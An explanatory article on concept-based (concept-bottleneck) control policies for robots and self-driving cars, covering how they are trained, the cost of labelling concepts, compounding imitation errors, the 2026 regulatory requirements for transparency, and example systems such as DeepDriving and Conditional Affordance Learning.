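# Concept-based policies in robotics and autonomous driving, and the labels they need

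## What a concept-based policy is

A concept-based policy is a program that controls a robot, a car or a simulated agent in two steps. First it estimates a short list of quantities that people have names for, such as "stopped vehicle ahead", "close to a cyclist" or "door open". Then it chooses an action using only those estimates. The more common design is a single neural network that turns camera pixels into steering and braking through many intermediate numbers that have no names. With a concept-based policy, a person can read the estimates, compare them with the road, and change one to see whether the car would have acted differently.

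*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) trained such policies for teams of simulated agents, and *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) used a related method on a real self-driving car. To train a concept-based policy, somebody has to supply the true values of the listed quantities, because ordinary recordings of cars and robots do not contain them.

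### Policies, and two ways to train them

A policy is the function that turns what a robot or car observes into an action. It is usually written a = π(s), where s is the state (here, the sensor readings at one moment), a is the action and π is the policy. Many policies instead return a probability for each possible action. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical driving policy. It takes a camera image, the car's position and speed, and a navigation instruction, and outputs a planned path with a speed profile. Ordinary controllers then convert that plan into steering, throttle and brake.

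Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Engineers record a human driver or, in a simulator, a program that knows the exact position of every other road user. They then fit the policy so that its output in each recorded state is close to what the expert did. Zhong and colleagues minimise the sum of absolute differences between the planned path and the expert's path, plus the same sum for progress along the path. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) calls imitation the mainstream industrial approach to driving and lists low annotation requirements among its advantages. Imitation needs little annotation because the recording already shows what the expert did, such as when the driver braked.

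Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward (such as a small bonus for progress or a large penalty for a collision), and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. That sum usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because the agent learns by trial and error, training mostly happens in simulators.

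Developers also combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. *CRAFT* (2026) starts from driving policies trained by imitation and fine-tunes them on reward in closed loop, where the simulator executes the policy's actions and the scene changes in response. This is difficult because informative events are sparse, and most seconds of driving contain nothing a policy could learn from about collisions.

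### The concept bottleneck

The design that most concept-based policies follow comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked with knee x-rays and photographs of birds. They took an ordinary neural network, resized one of its layers to exactly k units, one for each concept, and added a training loss that pulls each unit towards the true value of its concept. Everything up to that layer is the concept predictor, g. Everything after it, in a policy, is the action head, f. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write the resulting policy as

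a = f(g(s)).

The state s can influence the action only through the k numbers that g produces, which is why the design is called a "bottleneck". Two similar designs lack this restriction. In the first, the network predicts the concepts as a side output, next to the action. It can display "stopped vehicle ahead: 0.9" on a screen, but overwriting that number has no effect on the brakes. In the second, the action head receives both the concepts and the camera image. Overwriting a concept can then change the action, but the head may still detect the stopped vehicle from the image, and nobody can tell how much of the decision depended on the concept. Koh and colleagues distinguish both designs from a true bottleneck for these reasons.

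Another option is to leave the network unchanged and try to read the concepts from its inner layers after training. Koh and colleagues also tried this, using simple linear read-outs. On the bird photographs, the read-outs got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for a bottleneck. A network that wasn't trained on a concept may not represent it in a form that is easy to recover.

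### A braking decision worked by hand

Take a car with three concepts and a very simple action head. At some moment the concept predictor returns 0.9 for "stopped vehicle ahead", 0.1 for "close to cyclist" and 0.8 for "green light", where 0 means surely absent and 1 surely present. The action head computes a brake score,

4 × (stopped vehicle) + 3 × (close to cyclist) − 2 × (green light) − 1,

and the car brakes if the score is above zero. Here that gives 3.6 + 0.3 − 1.6 − 1 = 1.3, so the car brakes.

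An intervention overwrites a concept estimate by hand, either to see how the action changes or to correct a mistake. Setting the first concept, the stopped vehicle, to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the score to 0.3 − 1.6 − 1 = −2.3, and the car drives on. Setting only "close to cyclist" to 0 gives a score of 1.0, and setting only "green light" to 0 gives 2.9, so the car brakes in both cases. Of these three changes, only the first reverses the decision. If the other estimates stay the same, the car brakes as long as the stopped-vehicle estimate is above 0.575.

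This statement describes the policy, and the vehicle is still on the road. Koh and colleagues make the same point with a medical example. Swelling in a knee may help a model predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can still improve its prediction.

Correcting a few concept estimates can make a model's output more accurate. On the x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten concept estimates with the true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The experiment took those values from existing annotations, and a person in a hurry would sometimes supply wrong ones. Ye and colleagues show that changing a concept can also change a policy's actions. In DoorKey, a small grid world with a door, they changed only the concept of whether the door is open, and the agent's next move changed.

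### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training a bottleneck means fitting two parts with two losses. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the estimates g(s) are from the true concept values c. The action loss, L_A, measures how far the chosen action is from the expert's in imitation learning, and is replaced by a loss computed from reward in reinforcement learning. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses to train the two parts.

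Independent training fits the predictor and the head separately. The predictor g minimises L_C(g(s), c), and the head f minimises L_A(f(c), a), taking the true concept values as input. The head receives g's estimates only when the car drives.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on what g actually outputs, by minimising L_A(f(g(s)), a).

Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

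L_A(f(g(s)), a) + λ L_C(g(s), c),

where the number λ sets how much the concepts count against the action. As λ goes to zero the concept labels drop out and an ordinary opaque network remains. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

The braking example shows how independent and sequential training differ. Suppose a stopped van stands half in shadow, and g returns 0.6 for "stopped vehicle ahead", 0 for the cyclist and 0.9 for the green light. The true values are 1, 0 and 1, which give a score of 1, so a head fitted on true values would correctly brake if it received them. With g's estimates, the score is 2.4 − 1.8 − 1 = −0.4, and the car drives on. Independent training fits f only on true values, so its training data never included a 0.6. Sequential training fits f on g's estimates, so it could have adjusted the weights to allow for uncertain values like this one.

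Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on their two tasks. The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, with the concepts rescaled to a common unit, and the bird figures are shares of wrong answers. The last row gives the errors of a network trained without concepts, whose concept errors come from the linear read-outs described above.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
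|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Concept accuracy hardly depended on the training mode, which looks like a strong argument for joint training.

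It is weaker than it looks, because Koh and colleagues chose λ to keep concept accuracy high. On the x-rays they also trained a joint model with λ = 0.01. Its concepts matched the true ones less well, and replacing its concept estimates with the true values made its grades slightly worse. They had chosen the same λ for the birds, where it did no such harm to concept accuracy, so a safe setting for one task does not necessarily carry over to another. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using synthetic images of coloured shapes. As λ was lowered, the models still solved the task almost perfectly, but their concept estimates fell to chance agreement with the truth. The units labelled as concepts were carrying other information, a failure called leakage.

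Under intervention, with all ten x-ray concepts replaced by their true values, the independent model graded better than the sequential and joint ones because its head had been trained on true values. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe the same trade-off: joint training usually predicts best but lets the concepts drift, independent training keeps their meaning but suffers from the mismatch in the van example, and sequential training falls between the two. However, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which sequential training, like joint training, tended to pack extra information about the input into the concept values. For a car whose concept layer is supposed to explain its braking, it may be worth giving up a few points of accuracy for concepts that mean what their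 names suggest, but that depends on how many points, since lower accuracy in traffic also affects safety.

### Why the labels are missing

Each of the three modes needs c, the true concept values, and driving differs from x-rays in what it takes to get them. At ten frames a second, one hour of driving contains 36,000 states, or 108,000 values for three concepts. The camera records only pixels, and the car's log adds speed, steering and brake pressure, so the recordings include the action labels but not the concept labels. At one second per value, an annotator would need thirty hours to label that hour of driving.

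Koh and colleagues used data that was already annotated. Radiologists had graded the knees, and crowdworkers had described the birds. The bird descriptions were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This works for wing colour because it belongs to the species, but a driving concept such as "close to cyclist" can change from false to true within a second, so someone has to label it frame by frame.

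Rare concepts are especially hard to learn. Koh and colleagues discarded eight of the eighteen clinical features in the x-ray data because at least 95% of the training images lacked them. There were too few positive cases to learn from, and keeping those features in the bottleneck made the grading less accurate. A road policy can hardly discard concepts on the same basis, because the one a designer would least like to drop, "pedestrian stepping into the lane", is surely absent from far more than 95% of frames.

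Sequential training can reduce the number of labels needed. Once g is frozen, fitting f takes only states and actions, because g supplies the concept values. A developer can in principle fit g on a modest set of labelled states (observations that come with the true values of all their concepts) and fit f on everything else the fleet has recorded. How small the labelled set can be depends on which states it contains.

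### Acting in sequence

A policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's. If a driving policy brakes late, the next frame shows the van ahead closer than it should be, and the policy has to act on that frame.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how an imitating policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visited, its expected number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε in the worst case, rather than Tε. This is because one mistake can lead into states that the expert never demonstrated, where the policy errs more often. For a minute of driving at ten decisions a second (T = 600) and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst-case bound is 360 mistakes, compared with 0.6 if mistakes did not compound. Real driving will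 usually fall well short of the bound, since many small errors are harmless or correct themselves, but quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

Recent driving systems show the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues compared the training data of SimLingo, a widely used camera-based driving model, with the model's own driving in simulation. Moments with less than two seconds to a collision were rare in the training data but frequent when the model drove, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. For robot arms, *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to views absent from the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) concludes that low error on recorded data is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

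Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the partly trained policy act, collects the expert's actions for the states the policy reaches, adds them to the data and trains the policy again. If the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². Zhong and colleagues applied a refined version to SimLingo and raised its driving score on long routes from 22 to 44.

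For a concept-based policy, this remedy requires concept labels for the new states as well as the expert's actions. The concept predictor g must also be accurate in those states, and one trained on calm, well-spaced traffic has had few examples of a bumper three metres away. Ye and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has the same problem from the start, because a beginner's policy stays near the initial states, while a better one reaches parts of the environment, and concepts, that the beginner never encountered. If an agent cannot open a door during the first hour of training, a developer who uses the whole label budget in that hour will have no labels for the room behind it.

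## What transparency requirements ask of a driving or robot policy

Labeling driving data with concepts takes a lot of work, and researchers sometimes cite regulation as a reason to do it. The driving rules described below require documents, recorded data and a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe, all of which a manufacturer can supply for an opaque network. None of them requires a policy whose decisions a person can read. The rule that comes closest to requiring an explanation applies to robots and other machinery.

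### Who needs to see what

Four groups of people ask for transparency, and they need different things.

A regulator needs test evidence to decide whether a type of vehicle may go on sale, and records to investigate a crash. It does not need to follow each decision as the car makes it.

A safety assessor checks the manufacturer's safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor must be able to trace every claim to its evidence. For example, a claim that the car recognises stopped vehicles requires a definition of a stopped vehicle, test data that includes stopped vehicles, and a measured detection rate.

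People who supervise a machine, such as safety drivers, remote operators or workers standing next to a robot arm, need to know what the machine will do next early enough to step in. Kenny and colleagues designed their explanations for these supervisors.

When a policy takes a wrong action, an engineer wants to know which part to repair. With a concept bottleneck, the engineer can replace the concept estimates with the true values and run the action head again. If the action is now right, the fault lies in the concept predictor. If it is still wrong, either the head is at fault or the concept list lacks a concept that mattered. In the example of the half-shadowed van, the true values make the car brake, so the predictor needs repair.

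### The legal position in October 2026

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Must people be able to interpret the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force | Safety case, safety management, monitoring, data storage | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended since 2022 | Documentation, safety concept, tests, reports from service | No |
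| EU AI Act, Article 13 | From August 2028 for AI inside products | Outputs that users can interpret, instructions for use | To a degree, but not directly for cars |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, with details left to regulations | Safe and legal driving, information for authorities | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Due to apply from January 2027 | Records of safety decisions, communication of planned actions | The machine must give reasons, in whatever way the maker chooses |
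| US federal policy | Voluntary guidance under revision | No safety rule specific to automated driving | No |

The newest rules come from the United Nations forum for vehicle standards, which approved them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing on the drafts, describes two versions. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as the EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and Canada may turn into national law.

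Both versions require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety, calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A single network from camera to steering and a policy with a concept layer therefore face the same requirement.

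The rules also require the car to store data. A proposal of April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These images show an investigator what was in front of the car, but not what the policy inferred from them. A manufacturer whose policy has a concept layer could store the concept estimates too. Three concepts at ten frames a second come to 420 numbers over the fourteen seconds, which take up almost no storage.

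The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the UN Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, later than the one month that Connected Automated Driving expected.

The EU already has specific rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in predefined areas, on predefined routes or in car parks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) states that these systems are too complex to assess by performance tests alone, so the manufacturer must also provide documentation. In the 2022 text, this documentation includes a block diagram of the software, the safety concept, the conditions under which the car calls an operator, and an entry headed "Means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined" (ADS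 stands for automated driving system). That entry is the closest the file comes to requiring an explanation of how the policy makes decisions. It requires a description but no particular design, so the maker of an opaque network could plausibly complete it by describing how the network was trained.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act looks stricter, but carmakers have no duty under it today. It requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 2(2) exempts products that fall under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 13. Instead, the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes later vehicle rules, which could create a similar duty.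 The European Commission's *Article 109* inserts that clause into the vehicle safety regulation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* gives the matching clause for the type-approval regulation.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026).

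Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act gives inspectors powers to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety-relevant information. A company must therefore be honest about what it knows of its policy, but the Act does not require it to build a policy it can explain.

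The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation, including how it might affect innovation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment among the draft's provisions. On 31 July the agency began to update its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases and remote assistance, and comments are open until July 2027.

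### Robots have to say why

The 2023 EU Machinery Regulation contains the strongest wording on explanation. One of its essential requirements, on ergonomics, applies to machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", its term for certain machine-learning systems. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for example "what it is going to do and why". Under a separate requirement, a machine whose software performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

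A concept-based policy could quite directly meet the duty to give reasons. A robot arm could announce that it is about to stop and give "person within reach" as the reason, because that estimate changed its action. However, the wording requires a comprehensible reason and does not mention a faithful one, meaning one that determined the action. A language model that watched the arm and wrote plausible post-hoc explanations might also comply, even though the arm's decisions would not have depended on them.

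The Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation, as shown by its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Robot makers therefore have to check the regulation's 2023 wording against the amended text. They have to do the same for the AI Act, which in its 2024 form applied Article 13 directly to machinery but not to cars.

### Two voluntary standards

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public, certification bodies and accident investigators. For users, the low levels consist of documentation and training material. At level 3, the user can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief answer at once. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

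Level 4 resembles an intervention on a concept. An operator can set "close to cyclist" to 0 to see whether the car would still brake with no cyclist nearby. However, the standard does not prescribe how a system produces its answers, and manufacturers can choose which level to aim for.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from the American standards body UL, takes the same approach as the UN rules. The manufacturer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether it covers the hazards and topics that the standard lists, including those specific to machine learning. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance or prescribe a type of network. But the assessor has to accept the safety case, and a concept layer might fill a gap in the case for an opaque network.

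### Putting concepts into a safety argument

The most detailed proposal for filling that gap is *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and two universities. It examines one component of a motorway assistant that hands control back to the driver at roadworks. The component classifies photographs of traffic signs, and if it misses a Roadwork sign, the driver may get no request to take over.

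The specification for this component is "Roadwork signs shall be detected". Developers train an ordinary network on labelled photographs, then measure its recall, the share of real roadwork signs it finds. They can't tell from a high recall which features the network uses. It might rely on the symbol on the sign, or on something in the background that often appears near roadworks. Safety engineers call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the semantic gap.

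The safety case is a tree drawn in a standard notation called Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined context. The strategy below it is to show that the developers found and reduced the component's weaknesses at every stage. This strategy splits into five smaller goals, covering the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance and the behaviour in operation. Each branch ends in evidence, and boxes at the side state the assumptions. Costa de Araujo and colleagues took this tree from earlier work and used concepts to strengthen every branch except the one for data.

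The researchers began with the specification. They described each of the 43 kinds of traffic sign in a German benchmark using 43 yes-or-no concepts for colour, border, shape, numbers and symbols. (The matching numbers are a coincidence.) A Roadwork sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. Anyone can check this description against the official sign.

They then required an ordinary network's recall and precision on Roadwork signs to exceed a threshold. For the bottleneck, they also required the recall of "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site" on those signs to exceed a threshold. Each new requirement has its own test result, which goes into the tree as evidence and connects a phrase in the specification to the network's measured behavior.

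For the design branch, the researchers trained the two parts in sequence and rounded every concept estimate to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part, which removes the decimals through which leakage can occur. For the operation branch, they wrote rules that a plausible set of concepts must satisfy. For example, a sign has exactly one main colour, exactly one shape and at most one border colour. In one photograph, the network found no colour, border or shape on a priority-road sign and classified it as No entry. This broke two rules, so a monitor in the car could have rejected the result.

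The bottleneck reduced accuracy. Over fifty training runs it classified 97.3% of signs correctly on average, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, so it made almost three times as many errors. Its recall on Roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower. The best bottleneck model missed one Roadwork sign. It recognised the white triangle and the red border but not the symbol, so the concepts it detected matched the description of a Yield sign. The cause of that error is immediately visible, although the best ordinary network had higher recall.

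The researchers also counted how often concepts and signs were right together, for one model on 12,630 test photographs.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

All 285 errors came with a wrong concept, so an engineer would improve the concept predictor and leave the second part alone. The lack of errors when every concept was right is weaker evidence for the second part than it looks, because every photograph of a given kind of sign has the same true concepts. The 12,288 photographs with correct concepts therefore gave the second part at most 43 different inputs. An assessor could check all 43 by hand, which nobody can do with the inputs of an ordinary network. But 43 yes-or-no concepts allow about 8.8 trillion combinations, and the table contains little about what happens when some concepts are wrong. Costa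 de Araujo and colleagues find the 57 photographs with a right answer and a wrong concept particularly worrying, because the displayed reasons do not fit the sign.

The rules also miss errors that produce a valid description of the wrong sign, because they catch only descriptions that fit no sign. They allow a sign without a symbol, so the missed Roadwork sign breaks none of them. The worst case in the paper, a degraded photograph of an ice warning that the network classified as Keep right, breaks none either. The network got seven concepts wrong, but "blue", "round" and "arrow" are consistent with each other. Counting the wrong concepts helps engineers find the worst failures afterwards, but the car cannot do this on the road, where nobody supplies the true values.

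All of this concerns the classification of single photographs. The component does not choose steering or braking, and its errors do not change the next image it receives. Labelling also took unusually little work. As with the wing colours of the birds, one description per kind was enough, so 43 values for each of 43 kinds, or 1,849 in total, labelled the whole data set. Driving concepts cannot be labelled this way. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect difficulty with pedestrians, whose defining features are hard to list. They add that the concept predictor remains a black box, and that when two concepts usually occur together, it is hard to tell whether the network has learned each of them. The proposal is a convincing plan for organising a safety argument, but nobody has yet used it to show that a driving policy is safe.

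### How the audience changes the design

An assessor needs concepts that match the specification and have definitions that leave little room for dispute. Some such definitions already exist in law. For a car approaching another at constant speed, the European Commission defines time to collision as the distance between them divided by the difference in speed. A gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres a second give two seconds. Anyone with measured positions and speeds can therefore check whether the concept "less than two seconds to collision" applies. Two annotators may well disagree about "dangerous situation", because it has no true value to compute.

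A longer list of concepts covers more of the specification but needs more labels. If labeling three concepts in one hour of driving takes 30 hours, labeling 40 at the same rate takes 400.

A supervisor can't use forty concepts while the vehicle is moving, and the driving model that Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* has 643. They propose using the model's attention weights, which indicate the moments in a sequence that its prediction draws on most, to choose when to show the driver an explanation. The display also has to select a few concepts to show. One reasonable choice is to show those that would change the action if they were reversed. In the braking example with three concepts, that leaves only "stopped vehicle ahead".

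The explanation a supervisor needs also depends on what they are allowed to do. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, an on-board or remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, or order the car to stop safely, but may not drive it. This operator mostly needs to see the proposed manoeuvre and the reason for it. A safety driver with a hand on the wheel has perhaps a second to react, so a single word may be all that is useful.

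An engineer needs concepts that change the policy's behavior when overwritten. A network that predicts concepts only as a side output may satisfy a supervisor for a while, because its display looks the same as a true bottleneck's, but it is useless for finding a fault. An assessor should also reject it if the safety case claims that the car brakes because it has detected a stopped vehicle. Whether a true bottleneck supports that claim depends on what information its concept values carry, which must be tested separately.

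### Do the requirements drive these designs?

Echterhoff and colleagues write that a lack of interpretability creates problems for "trust, safety, and regulatory compliance". They also hope that explanations will help users accept automated cars. They name no law, and when they published in 2023, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles required documentation and a safety concept but not a readable policy. Costa de Araujo and colleagues cite ISO 26262, an industry standard that requires a safety argument for a car's electronics, and start from the difficulty of writing one for a neural network. They chose a concept bottleneck to help supply that argument, but the standard does not require one.

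Two papers are a small sample, but the legal texts support the same conclusion. A company that trains an opaque policy and gathers enough evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads can seek approval under the UN rules on the same terms as anyone else. It would avoid the cost of concept labels and any loss of accuracy from using concepts. That loss also matters legally, because the standard in the UN rules is a competent human driver, and a system that drives worse is not excused because it can explain its decisions.

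The argument for concepts is economic: they can make a safety case less expensive to support. Rules built on safety cases require the manufacturer to find convincing evidence, and a concept layer makes some claims easier to support. If an assessor asks how the car distinguishes a stopped van from a parked one, concept-level test results answer the question more directly than a record of many safe kilometres. Whether that advantage justifies several hundred hours of annotation depends on how much evidence the assessor would otherwise demand. The UN regulation has not yet entered into force, so there are no approvals under it to judge from.

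## Driving models trained to predict concepts before controls

The effort a concept layer requires depends mostly on where the true concept values come from. Researchers trained the first driving models with such a layer in simulators, whose software stores the exact position of every car, so obtaining the values took almost no effort. Later researchers used recordings of real streets, for which people or other models have to supply the values.

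### Distances and angles from a racing game

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) trained a network to estimate 13 numbers, which they called affordance indicators, from a camera image, and wrote the rest of the driving program by hand. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's term for a property of the surroundings that permits or limits an action, such as the free distance ahead. Each indicator is a concept with a numerical value.

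One indicator is the angle between the car's heading and the road. Seven apply while the car is inside a lane. They are the distances to four lane markings and to the next car in its own lane and in the lane on either side. Five others replace those seven while the car straddles a marking, as it does when changing lanes. An indicator can also be inactive, for example when there is no lane on the left.

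The hand-written controller steers by

steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width),

where C depends on the driving conditions. To change lanes, the program substitutes the centre line of the target lane. It aims for 72 km/h and slows down in bends. Behind a slower car it tries the left lane, then the right lane, and otherwise reduces its speed as the gap shrinks. Anyone with the 13 numbers, the car's speed and this short program can work out why the car changed lanes.

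In concept-bottleneck terms, the controller is an action head f that needs no training, and the concept predictor g learns only from the indicators' true values. Because g's training does not reward good driving, it creates no pressure to encode extra information in the indicators.

A person drove for 12 hours in TORCS, an open-source racing game, while the game recorded 484,815 images and the true values of the indicators for each. The driver deliberately left the road and hit other cars, so the training set included states that a careful driver rarely reaches but a faulty policy soon does.

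The system drove without a collision on tracks it had not been trained on. Its estimates of lane position were off by less than 20 centimetres on average. Its estimates of the distance to the car ahead in the same lane were off by 4.7 metres on average, and became noisy beyond 30 metres, where a car covers only a few pixels. A car travelling at 72 km/h covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the speed limit partly explains the lack of collisions.

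Chen and colleagues also trained a network to map images directly to steering. In traffic, it drove erratically and often hit the car in front. However, it was trained on about 80,000 images, a sixth as many as the indicator network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the indicators.

The controller never drove a real car, but Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to locate nearby cars in KITTI, a set of real street recordings with laser-scanner measurements. Its estimates of the distance ahead to each car were off by an average of 5.8 metres, the same as a conventional car detector's.

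### Six concepts for a simulated town

TORCS has no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, took the idea to CARLA, a simulator with streets, traffic lights and people who cross the road. Their network estimates six concepts from recent camera images:

- whether the car must make an emergency stop ("hazard stop")
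- whether a red traffic light applies to it
- the speed limit on a sign, if there is one
- the distance to the vehicle ahead, up to 50 metres
- the angle between the car and the road
- the distance to the centre line the car should follow

The last two depend on the route, because a car turning left at a junction follows a different line from one going straight. The network therefore has separate outputs for "left", "right" and "straight", and the navigation command selects among them.

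The controller ranks its possible states by urgency. An emergency stop comes first, followed by a red light, driving too fast, following another car, and cruising. If the estimated probability of "hazard stop" exceeds 0.7, the car brakes fully. A red light needs a probability above 0.9, which reduces false alarms. The steering angle δ comes from

δ = ψ + arctan(k d / v),

where ψ is the angle to the road, d the distance to the centre line, v the speed and k a constant. An extra term damps swaying.

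The CARLA simulator supplies the position of every road user and the colour of every traffic light, but no "hazard stop" label. Sauer and colleagues defined this concept as true when another car or a pedestrian is inside a rectangle 4 metres wide and 8.2 metres long in front of the car. They used rules like this to label about 240,000 images automatically. In a tenth of the training episodes, they fed the controller a false distance of zero to cause rear-end collisions, which would otherwise have been missing from the data.

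An assessor can check this definition exactly, but it is not necessarily a good one at every speed. At 60 km/h the car covers 8.2 metres in about half a second. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, "hazard stop" correctly stays false until it is probably too late to stop. Sauer and colleagues deliberately kept the rectangle short so that the car would brake fully only when nothing else could prevent a crash. In the comparison below, the car drove at no more than 20 km/h.

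The table gives the percentage of trips each system completed in the hardest task, navigating a town with traffic and pedestrians.

| System | Training town, known weather | Training town, new weather | New town, known weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six concepts | 83 | 82 | 64 | 64 |
| Imitation learning | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Modular pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

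In the training town, the concepts brought no advantage over imitation, but in the new town the concept-based car completed far more trips. In weather seen during training, it also drove 26 kilometres there between collisions with pedestrians, compared with less than 3 for the others. It hit railings, traffic lights and other fixed objects about as often as they did, roughly every 400 metres. It also differs from the other systems in using a sequence of images and a carefully tuned controller, which may account for part of the gain.

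The researchers used the six numbers to trace a failure to a single concept, the estimated distance to the centre line. In one kind of weather, tree shadows made this estimate inaccurate, and the car drifted off the street.

Automatic labels can come from maps as well as simulators. In *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Uwabeza Vianney and Cao (2019) labeled Google Street View images with road attributes from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. Such a map can provide labels for the road, but not for people crossing it when an image is taken.

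### Reasons for actions on real streets

In real recordings, people have to label the concepts that involve other road users. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a data set labelled by paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It consists of 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos, and each clip has at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. The workers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green", "obstacle: person" or "solid line on the left".

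That makes about 481,000 yes-or-no values for the reasons. At one second each, labeling them would have taken the workers 134 hours, even though each clip has only one set of labels, which the models use for its last frame. The racing game supplied 13 values per image for more than twenty times as many images.

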